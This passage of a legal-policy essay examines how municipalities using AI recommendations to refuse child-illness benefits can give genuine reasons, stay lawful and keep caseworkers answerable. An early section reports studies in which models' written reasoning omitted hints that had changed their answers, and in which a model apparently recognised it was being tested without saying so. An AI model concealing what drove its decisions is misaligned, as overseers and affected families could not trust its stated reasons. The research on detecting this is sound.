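In other cases the same language model makes the recommendation and gives the reasons. Many recent models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. To test whether these steps are faithful, researchers ask a model a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that someone favours answer B. If the answer changes to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues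 found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% of the time for the best. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody.

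Young also searched for keywords separately in the chains of thought and the final answers. About 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Parent A's letter would correspond to the final answer. Under either explanation, a municipality that keeps only the letter would discard the text in which an improper influence is most likely to show up.

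These percentages are rough, since the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young applied three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases. A benefits file also differs greatly from a multiple-choice question with a planted hint, but files do contain hints, such as an old note in which a colleague calls the parent's claims exaggerated. In an earlier experiment with logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If casework is similar, a model that was helped by the colleague's note might not mention it in the draft.

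The chain of thought may also have little to do with the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) discusses evidence that it can be "performative", meaning that a model goes on producing steps long after it has settled on an answer. Models tend to be more faithful when they need the steps to solve the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are more faithful than others but still far from perfect. Unfortunately, a model can probably reach the answer "refuse" without writing any steps.

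An authority can check a draft without settling these debates. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factors the model called decisive and see whether its answer changes accordingly. If the draft to Parent A relies on the child's attendance on 72 of 80 days, the municipality can change 72 to 20 and run the file again.

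If the model still recommends "refuse" and now relies on the inhaler, the attendance was not decisive. It may still have been a genuine ground, because two grounds can each be enough alone. The municipality should therefore test the model with all the stated grounds reversed at once. If it still returned "refuse" for a child who was rarely at nursery, needed weekly hospital treatment and, according to three doctors, slept badly, it would be responding to something not stated in the letter.

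### Looking inside the model

Looking inside the model to see what it relied on would be more direct. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to do this completely, by breaking models down into parts that people could understand. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from this goal towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

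Anthropic made this change partly because it worries that written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning is becoming less informative, experiments on older models may make written reasons look more trustworthy than they now are.

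Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns the numbers inside the model into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the numbers. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

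However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description of the model's activity could be unfaithful. Anthropic uses such tools for monitoring but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can already understand most individual neurons in very large models, and that the field gave up on them because it misread some early evidence. Even if he is right, a municipality that rents a model from a supplier may have no access to its neurons, though it can always change an input and run the file again.

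A complete account of the model could show that the colleague's note had changed the recommendation and that the letter was therefore untruthful. But that account would be a causal explanation, and somebody would still have to supply the legal explanation.

### Grounds that the official forms herself

The simplest way for the caseworker to have reasons of her own is to assess the case before she sees the recommendation. She could read the file, write down her provisional view and two or three grounds for it, and then open the system's result. If the result matches her provisional view, her grounds explain the refusal, and the recommendation only confirms it.

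If the system disagrees, she may reconsider. Baum and colleagues think she needs the system's reasons at this point, so that she can tell what the disagreement is about. Suppose she had wanted to grant the claim, but rereads the file and finds a hospital report she had missed. She can cite the report in the letter as her reason for refusing. If she finds nothing new and refuses only because the system is usually right, she could honestly write only that the municipality considered the case evenly balanced and followed the software. Few authorities would want to send that letter, and their reluctance is a fair sign that this is not the kind of reason the statute was meant to require.

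A caseworker who sees the system's "refuse" first can still assess the file with an open mind, but she cannot easily be sure that she did, and nobody else can check. A note written before she sees the output is useful mainly as evidence. Such a note would have settled the question about the caseworker who wrote a flawless letter after making up her mind.

The obvious drawback is time. A caseworker with six minutes for a file cannot assess it, write down her grounds, compare them with the recommendation and then draft a letter. A municipality that bought the system to save her the assessment will not want her to do it first.

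### Comparing human and machine drafts

Olsen and his co-authors propose two ways to organise the work, both meant to keep human judgement in the process without giving up the savings. Both apply to systems that draft whole decisions, and in both a senior official finalises and signs each decision.

In the *split caseload*, the authority divides incoming cases at random. The system drafts the decisions in one half and a team of caseworkers drafts those in the other. The senior official finalises all of them, and the authority regularly retrains the system on the results. This is meant to prevent the system from freezing the law at the date of its original training data, as it would if it learned only from its own drafts. For example, if doctors begin to recognise a new childhood illness, the caseworkers can take account of it, and the system can then learn from their decisions.

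In the *administrative Turing test*, a caseworker and the system each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing who or what wrote each, and finalises the one that is more convincing and explains the result better to the citizen. The name comes from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine shows the ability to think if a judge who exchanges written messages with it and with a person cannot tell them apart.

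This test measures how a text reads, not what produced it. Suppose the system based its recommendation in Parent A's case on the past benefit claims, but its draft discusses the nursery and the inhaler. The senior official finds this draft clearer than the caseworker's and signs it. She could not have discovered the role of the past claims from anything in front of her. The test has also become easier to pass since Olsen and his co-authors proposed it in 2021, because language models now write better letters than many busy caseworkers. And because the authority trains the system on the drafts that senior officials choose, the system may gradually learn what persuades them.

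Olsen and his co-authors reply that we never really know why a human caseworker reached her conclusion either. We can only judge whether her explanation is accurate enough and meets the legal duty. As for retrospective justifications, they think that comparing human and machine drafts makes it easier to detect rubber-stamping. They also expect decisions made this way to be "more authentic" than those of people or machines alone, because the system can draw on far more of the authority's earlier practice.

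If an explanation only has to be accurate about the child's illness and the law, a reader with the file can check the machine's draft just as well as the caseworker's. If it also has to be accurate about what drove the decision, reading it is not enough in either case. But then the comparison with people weakens their conclusion, because a system is easier to test than a person, and our ignorance about human motives is a poor reason not to test the system. The municipality can delete the past claims from the file and run it again a thousand times, but it cannot make a caseworker forget that she has seen them.

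A better defence of the proposal is that the decision belongs to the senior official, whatever produced the draft. A judge who signs an opinion her clerk wrote makes its reasons her own if she has checked them and would have rejected them had they been wrong. The senior official could do the same if she reads the file as well as the drafts.

She is most likely to do so when the drafts reach opposite results, because she then has to decide who is right about the illness. In the earlier numerical example, the official and the system disagreed in 26 of every 100 files. In the other 74, she would mainly be choosing between two wordings of the same result. If she prefers the machine's wording, she discards the draft by the person who had formed her own view of the child, and Parent A receives the machine's draft, which has no author to phone.

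The senior official could avoid this by using the human draft whenever the two drafts agree, but then the system would save little work. The test saves no drafting time if a caseworker has to write a draft in every case, so an authority would probably run it only on a sample. Slosser, one of its inventors, adds in Verfassungsblog that citizens may not trust a standard explanation from a machine even if it is word for word what a caseworker would have written. He treats this distrust as a psychological rather than a legal obstacle. The distrust may be more reasonable than he allows, since a person who writes a standard explanation has at least had the chance to notice that it does not fit the case.

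The split caseload could reveal more than the blind comparison about whether reasons are genuine, although its inventors designed it for another purpose. Because cases are randomly assigned to the caseworkers or the system for drafting, the two halves should contain similar families. Suppose each half includes 100 children without a diagnosis, and the caseworkers' drafts refuse 50 of them while the system's drafts refuse 90. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it would show that the system treats undiagnosed children more harshly than the caseworkers do, even if each of its 90 refusal letters sounds sensible.

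## How the law decides whether a human made the decision

The municipality is legally responsible for refusing Parent A, but that does not settle whether the caseworker made the decision herself. If she did not, the refusal may be invalid, because statutes usually give a power to a particular body or office-holder, and a court may quash a decision that somebody else in effect made. Data protection law also gives people extra rights when no human took a proper part in the decision.

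### Delegation and dictation

English courts developed many of the relevant rules long before authorities used software. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, considers how they apply to automated decisions in his lecture *AI and Public Law*. If legislation requires a particular person to decide, she generally may not pass the decision to someone else. Doing so is *unlawful delegation*, and one objection is that it lets her avoid responsibility that is properly hers.

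Ministers cannot personally make every decision the law assigns to them. In *Carltona* (1943), a wartime case about requisitioning a factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that officials may use a minister's powers on his behalf, since he answers to Parliament for what they do. Sales warns against assuming that this extends to software. The same caution applies to statutes that let an authority delegate to another person, because the legislators who wrote them were seldom thinking about automation.

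According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025), the rule against delegation was meant to keep discretion, and political accountability for it, with the proper decision-maker. The rule has since come to allow a great deal of delegation, and Butler concludes that it faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms. A permissive rule is easier to defend when the delegate is an official whom a superior can question and discipline. *Around the Black Box* (2021), which proposes applying the *Carltona* principles to machine learning, discusses HART, software that Durham police used to score people's risk of reoffending. HART contained 4.2 million nested decision points. A senior officer can ask a junior colleague why she thought a suspect was dangerous, but he would learn little by tracing a path through HART.

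Parent A's municipality has not formally delegated anything, because a caseworker still signs each decision. The rule against acting *under dictation* fits the case better. An official breaks this rule if she makes the decision in name but lets someone else determine it. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect decided the case. Officials may lawfully take advice, but it is hard to say when advice becomes dictation.

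Two old cases about cinemas show how small the difference can be between making a decision and handing it to someone else. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had forbidden cinemas to show any film that the film industry's own censors had not certified. The court held this condition invalid because it handed the council's power to the censors. A few years later, London County Council imposed almost the same condition but kept the right to allow an uncertified film, and the court upheld it. If judges treated software the same way, almost any system would be lawful as long as a human could override it.

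Sales thinks the use of automated systems could be lawful if the human can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. Parent A's caseworker has the authority, but her competence is more doubtful because she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. With six minutes per file, she may not have considered all the data either. Sales also suggests that delegation may not be much of an issue where an active human uses AI as an aid, but the caseworker may not count as active.

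### Rules that nobody wrote

An official can also give up her discretion without obeying anyone. She *fetters* it if she follows a rule so rigidly that she no longer considers the individual case. The leading English case is *British Oxygen* (1970). The ministry refused the company an investment grant for gas cylinders because they cost about £20 each and ministry policy excluded items under £25, although the company had spent more than £4 million on them in total. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that an authority may have a policy, even a firm one, as long as it is willing to listen to someone with something new to say. Danish law similarly bars an authority from applying a fixed rule where the statute calls for an individual assessment.

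A system that has learned to refuse almost every child without a diagnosis applies something like a policy that nobody wrote down. British Oxygen knew about the £25 limit and could argue for an exception, but Parent A cannot, because neither the family nor the caseworker knows about the rule. The caseworker may believe that she is open to new arguments and still apply the rule every time she accepts a recommendation.

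Sales sees advantages in automation here too. Courts have come to value the consistent application of policies, which software can help with, and a family's income should not depend on which caseworker opens the file. But he doubts that AI is currently well suited to evaluative judgements, such as whether a person is "of good character". Whether an illness is serious seems to be the same kind of question. Better models may weaken that doubt, but an official with discretion would still have to be willing to make an exception.

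He suggests that authorities may have to use AI only as an aid, for example to flag cases for closer attention. Parent A's system could then flag two hospital stays that the caseworker had overlooked, without recommending a result.

### Proving who decided

Even if the law forbids dictation, Parent A would have to prove that it happened, while the authority can easily offer the caseworker's signature as evidence that a human decided. English judicial review relies mainly on written evidence. Judges do not normally hear cross-examination or order authorities to hand over documents, and depend instead on each authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. Sales expects that challenges to automated systems will require more expert evidence, and perhaps cross-examination of the experts, which would make the cases slower and more expensive.

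Canadian judges have accepted similar evidence. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian businessman challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because the immigration department had used software called Chinook. The Federal Court said that a visa officer, not the software, had made the decision, and that it would apply the usual test of reasonableness whether or not the department had used AI.

This may have been the right answer for Chinook, which displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and, according to the department, neither uses AI nor recommends a result. It would be a poor answer for a black box that recommends "refuse", because a court that looks only at the letter and the file will not discover that the recommendation determined the outcome.

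The same court was more demanding in *Barre* (2022). The refugee board had taken away two Somali women's refugee status after the government matched their photographs to those of Kenyan students. The women suspected that officials had used facial recognition software, but the government refused to disclose how it had made the match, and the board allowed this. The court set aside the board's decision. The women in *Barre* challenged a particular piece of evidence, whereas Haghshenas objected to how the department processed his application. Parent A would do better to follow *Barre* and demand to know the basis of the recommendation.

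In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a majority of the Federal Court went further and held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward sign of it. A tax office letter had told a man that paying about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the office then said he still owed interest. An official had generated the letter by entering details into a template program but had never decided to waive the interest, so the majority found that there had been no decision.

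Under that test, a caseworker who signs without thinking may not have made a decision. This could help Parent A, who could insist that somebody make one. But in *Pintarich* the citizen lost, because the test allowed the tax office to go back on its own letter.

### Countries that reserve decisions for people

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act sets two requirements for fully automated decisions. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) explains that a law must permit the automation, and that the authority must have no discretion, either in interpreting the statutory conditions or in choosing what to do once they are met.

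This may not rule out an automated refusal in a case like Parent A's. German lawyers usually treat an open term such as "serious illness" as a question of law, which a court can review in full. They recognise a margin of assessment only in special situations, such as the marking of exams. So section 35a might not reserve the hardest judgement in Parent A's case for an official. Many social benefits fall under a different rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which allows a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

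Section 35a also stops applying once a person takes part. If a German caseworker signs the system's recommendation, the decision is no longer fully automated. A court could still annul the decision because she had not used her discretion, but someone would first have to discover that she hadn't.

Italian judges have focused on whether people can understand the system and whether a human can correct it. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled in favour of teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts far from the ones they wanted. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026) cites this ruling as accepting automation for efficiency, provided that authorities respect the ordinary principles of administrative law. The judges thought that such software suited routine decisions without discretion. In December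 2019 the same court saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions, but it required the involvement of a person who could check the automated result and confirm or reject it.

Iorio reads the case law as guaranteeing that a human official always adopts the final measure, with the software as an aid. He also thinks the reasoning behind the machine's result must remain identifiable, which a black box would make difficult. In September 2025 Italy passed a general AI law, Law 132/2025, which allows public bodies to use AI to support their work and makes the human decision-maker solely responsible for the resulting decisions.

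That law is close to the solution Matthias called trivial. Under it, the citizen knows whom to blame, but unless the official's employer gives her the means to check the recommendation, the official may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the errors of a system she had little control over.

### "Solely" automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also distinguishes between human and automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A municipality that wanted to refuse benefits automatically would normally need such a law.

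The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including data about health. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and again with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child. Parent A is the applicant, but the file contains a lot of information about a child's illness, so a municipality would find full automation hard to justify.

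Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a caseworker genuinely decides, it does not apply and the municipality does not need a special law. The municipality therefore has a reason to put a person in the loop even if she does nothing useful. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines revised in 2018, which require more than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Sales's test for English law is very similar.

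### When a score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to apply Article 22 to a case in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender had turned down OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

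The Court set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. A score can meet all three if it plays a "determining role" in what somebody else does. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision, even though a bank made the contract.

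The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it would lack the information. The Houston teachers had much the same problem when their employer could not explain their scores because its supplier kept the calculation method secret.

*SCHUFA* may apply to Parent A. If caseworkers almost always refuse when the system recommends refusal, the recommendation itself may be the decision, even if a caseworker signs the refusal. Only the files in which the system recommends refusal would matter, so the municipality could not defend itself by showing that caseworkers often reject recommendations to grant. However, the judges did not say what percentage of recommendations must be followed, and part of their reasoning concerned a gap created by the division between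 two companies. A municipality that runs its own system could argue that no such gap exists within a single authority. That defence would be weak if its caseworkers know no more about the recommendation than the bank knew about the score.

A high rate of agreement is not conclusive either. The deciding factor should be how often the recommendation changes the caseworker's decision, as it did for most caseworkers in the imaginary experiment with a borderline file. An authority that has never measured this has little reason to be confident that its decisions fall outside Article 22.

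### What the authority would have to explain

If Article 22 does apply, Parent A has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it supplied suggested that she was creditworthy.

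The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The company also could not refuse to explain merely because the process was complex. If it believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it would have to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests.

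An expert in the case had recommended disclosing much more, including the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court thought it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so Parent A's municipality might choose a counterfactual that did not mention the past benefit claims. But the ruling also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used, so that explanation would fail.

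The GDPR can entitle people to a plain explanation of how an automated system used their data, in addition to any reasons the authority must give in its decision letter.

Parent A is guaranteed this account only if the decision was solely automated. A municipality that lets the system decide alone must explain how the system works. If it adds a caseworker whose involvement counts as genuine, it may have to provide only the letter, even if the caseworker cannot explain the recommendation.

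### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK has kept the distinction but changed the consequences. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22C covers significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the decision.

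The UK no longer prohibits most solely automated decisions in principle, though it still restricts those that use sensitive data such as health records. Whether human involvement was "meaningful" therefore now mainly determines which safeguards a person has. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes a parliamentary committee's warning that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

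These sensible conditions make the threshold hard for an outsider to apply. Parent A would have to know how long the caseworker spent on the file, what she saw and whether her manager discouraged overrides. The municipality has that information, but it also has an interest in calling her involvement meaningful. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Crick quotes, describes the existing British rules as "patchy and confused" and calls for a dedicated AI law. It also objects that powerful technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less able to identify the risks.

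### A duty to ask about the system

Huq looks for protection in cases where an official was meaningfully involved but relied on AI. He finds it in *Tameside*, a 1976 case. A newly elected council had dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan because he doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time, particularly since teachers were threatening not to cooperate.

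Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary should have asked whether the council was acting unreasonably, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. He also had not found out whether the council could carry out a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers. Lawyers now call the obligation to take reasonable steps to obtain the necessary information the *Tameside* duty.

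Huq argues that an authority which relies substantially on an AI recommendation must inquire into whether the system is reliable and suitable for the decision, as well as into the facts of the case. How much it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. Sales lists similar matters for courts to examine, such as whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, and how important the omitted factors are.

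For Parent A, suitability would include whether the old decisions in the training data followed the current guidance. A system could reproduce those decisions perfectly and still be unsuitable if earlier caseworkers had wrongly insisted on a diagnosis. Reliability would include how often the system wrongly refuses a family, as well as how often it is right overall.

English courts let authorities decide for themselves how much to find out before making a decision. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that further inquiries might be sensible or desirable without being legally necessary. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational.

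The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that courts can keep the standard, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is for the authority not to know whether the system works. *Balajigari* (2019) gives his argument some support, since the Court of Appeal said there that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

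Huq's reply is persuasive when an authority asked nothing, but less so when it asked a few ordinary questions. Suppose Parent A's municipality were in England, and its manager had read a supplier's report that the system matched 900 of 1,000 past decisions. Asking how many of the 100 mismatches were wrongful refusals of undiagnosed children would have been sensible, but many judges would hesitate to call her irrational for not asking. Her position would be much worse if caseworkers had told her that the system kept refusing such children and she had not investigated. Craig's stricter standard would matter most if she had received no such warning.

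English law already has one stricter duty of inquiry. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the details secret for commercial reasons, and officers reviewed each match before acting on it, but neither fact excused the police. The claimant did not have to show that the software was biased or that the police had been irrational. A similar duty would help a family that suspected discrimination, but not one whose only complaint was that the system assessed serious illness wrongly.

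Under Danish law, which governs the real Parent A, the national appeals board can send a case back because the municipality did not investigate it properly. The board does not have to find that the municipality was irrational. It would be a modest step to hold that a caseworker who relies on a recommendation has not investigated a case properly if nobody in the municipality has established that the recommendations are reliable.

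Such a duty applies mostly to the people who choose and test the system. A manager can ask about reliability once, for thousands of cases, while a caseworker with six minutes cannot. If the manager fails to ask, she is at fault for an identifiable omission, which makes indirect responsibility easier to establish. Even if she asks the right questions and buys a good system, the caseworker still has to judge whether this child's illness is serious.

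### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but that oversight does not exempt them from regulation. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits, so it would probably cover the system in Parent A's case.

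| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Mainly the supplier | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system |
| 26 | The authority | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; notice to people that the system helps make decisions about them |
| 86 | The authority | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

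Article 26 is the most relevant to the caseworker's working conditions. It does not mention caseloads, but a municipality that gives her six minutes per file would struggle to show that she has the necessary support. Article 14 is less reassuring about automation bias, since it requires the system to help people stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not be enough to resist it.

Article 86 would let Parent A ask what part the system played if the municipality based its decision on the system's output and the refusal had a significant adverse effect. The caseworker's signature would not remove this right. The municipality might still give little detail, because "the system recommended refusal and our caseworker agreed" accurately describes the system's role. Parent A would have to argue that this explanation is not meaningful without the factors behind the recommendation.

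Suppliers could also use a nominal human decision-maker to avoid the AI Act's high-risk classification. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A supplier might therefore claim that its system merely advises and the caseworker decides. However, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which in EU law includes automatically evaluating their health or economic situation using personal data. A system that processes Parent A's file to recommend a refusal almost certainly profiles Parent A.

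Parent A may have to wait for these protections. The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to have kept its original date, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those were also postponed, so Parent A probably could not rely on it before December 2027. The AI Act allows until 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using before the new duties apply.

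## Ways to keep someone answerable, and what each leaves open

Parent A's municipality does not have to wait for the AI Act to change how it works. It could buy a model that people can read, or compare the system's drafts blind with a caseworker's, but those remedies only improve the material the caseworker works from. Other remedies change who must answer for a decision, putting more of the burden on the people who buy the system, check the caseworkers or run the department. A few philosophers would rather leave some responsibility gaps open.

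### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard, in place of the official's review. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green wants the argument about responsibility to begin at this stage, before the algorithm makes its first recommendation.

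The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision. If the agency wanted people to work with the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they can, preferably from experiments first with lay people and then with its own staff. None of the 41 policies Green surveyed required such a test.

Parent A's municipality could test its system on 200 cases that the national appeals board has already decided. Caseworkers would decide half with the system and half without it, at six minutes a file. If the system did not help, the municipality could not use it. If it helped only when caseworkers had 20 minutes, the manager would have to ask for the extra hours in the same document, or explain to the council why she was not asking.

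An honest justification would also identify which decisions the system should change. Green criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court for contradicting itself in *Loomis* (2016). The court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, yet upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm for precision but defended it as a mere "second opinion".

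Green would hold the managers who wanted the system and the councillors who approved it answerable for its use. At present, blame tends to fall on front-line staff. After a false facial recognition match led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had put the software's error rate at 96%. Green would not excuse front-line staff entirely, but he would blame them less when their leaders gave them a task without evidence that they could do it.

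Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a comparable procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must publish a report on the proposed use and its effects, and the city council discusses it in public before voting. However, Green's evidence is mostly about the failures of human oversight, and he offers little to show that councils do better. An Australian cabinet committee approved Robodebt after reading a proposal that did not mention averaging. Councillors who rely on a supplier's brochure could make a similar mistake, and their vote would make the system look more respectable.

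Even a well-informed council could tell Parent A only why the municipality uses the system, not why this child's illness is not serious.

### Checking the reviewers

Once a system is in use, an authority can monitor how its officials treat the system's recommendations. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes this for American federal agencies, which reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. He suggests random audits and checks for officials who approve recommendations too fast to have reviewed them, never override one, or seem to override at random. In the highest-stakes cases, he would require officials to give their own reasons instead of just accepting or rejecting the output. The same requirement would remove the imbalance at the UK Home Office, where caseworkers seem to have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation.

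Caputo would also check the system's explanations. Someone would confirm that the evidence an explanation cites is in the record, and test whether its account of what mattered fits how the system behaves in similar cases. Parent A's municipality could run that test by altering facts in the file and rerunning it.

Review time can show that someone did not read a file, but not that they did. A caseworker who signs a 30-page file after 40 seconds has not read it, but one who signs after 20 minutes may have spent the time on something else. Publicising override rates adds to the problems with them described earlier, because an official who knows that a rate of zero will count against her can override a few recommendations for appearances. Caputo hopes to catch people who override at random, but it took several years of court data to identify the bail judges whose overrides did no good.

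Random audits are more promising, though small ones can miss rare faults. Suppose a senior caseworker reassesses 50 randomly chosen refusals without seeing the system's recommendations. If 10% of all refusals are clearly wrong, the chance that her sample contains none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. So she will almost certainly notice if the system unlawfully refuses many undiagnosed children, but she could easily miss a fault that affects a few children with a rare illness. When an illness is borderline, she and her colleague may disagree without either being wrong.

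Monitoring can also encourage the wrong kind of checking. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases, and they wanted to know exactly what their role was. The workshops were small and only covered grading, but a municipality that expected caseworkers to spend the same number of minutes on every file would push them towards checking everything, the approach these participants disliked.

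Monitoring makes the caseworker answerable for how carefully she reviews files, but it may do more to make her manager answerable. If the logs show that only one caseworker in 30 skips the file, the fault is probably hers, but if all 30 skip it, the manager has learned that the workload makes review impossible and can no longer say that she could not have known.

### Keeping the supplier within reach

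Managers can act on such findings only if they can examine and change the system. Caputo would require a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system an agency relies on. It would describe the system's purpose, data, tests, known weaknesses and later changes, and name the officials responsible for it. The dossier would form part of the record of any decision made with the system, so a claimant could challenge an inadequate test in court.

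Caputo advises agencies to insist on contracts that give them the right to audit the system, access to its data, and portability, meaning the ability to move to another supplier without starting again. Agencies also need staff who can evaluate what they buy. For core functions of government, he thinks the state may have to develop its own systems. A supplier could show trade secrets to a court and the claimant's experts in confidence, but a system so secret that nobody can evaluate it should not be used to help decide people's rights.

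Suppose the supplier retrains the model, and it now recommends refusal for 90% of undiagnosed children, up from 50%. Families would face a different test even though no one has amended the Child's Act. Caputo would treat an update that materially alters the standard in use as a change to the rule itself, so the agency would have to announce it, explain it and update the dossier.

In return, courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions was reasonable if independent auditors confirmed that the agency had met the required standards. A claimant could overcome that presumption by showing a specific flaw. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". He prefers it to reviewing an agency's account of what the AI did, because such accounts can be rationalisations.

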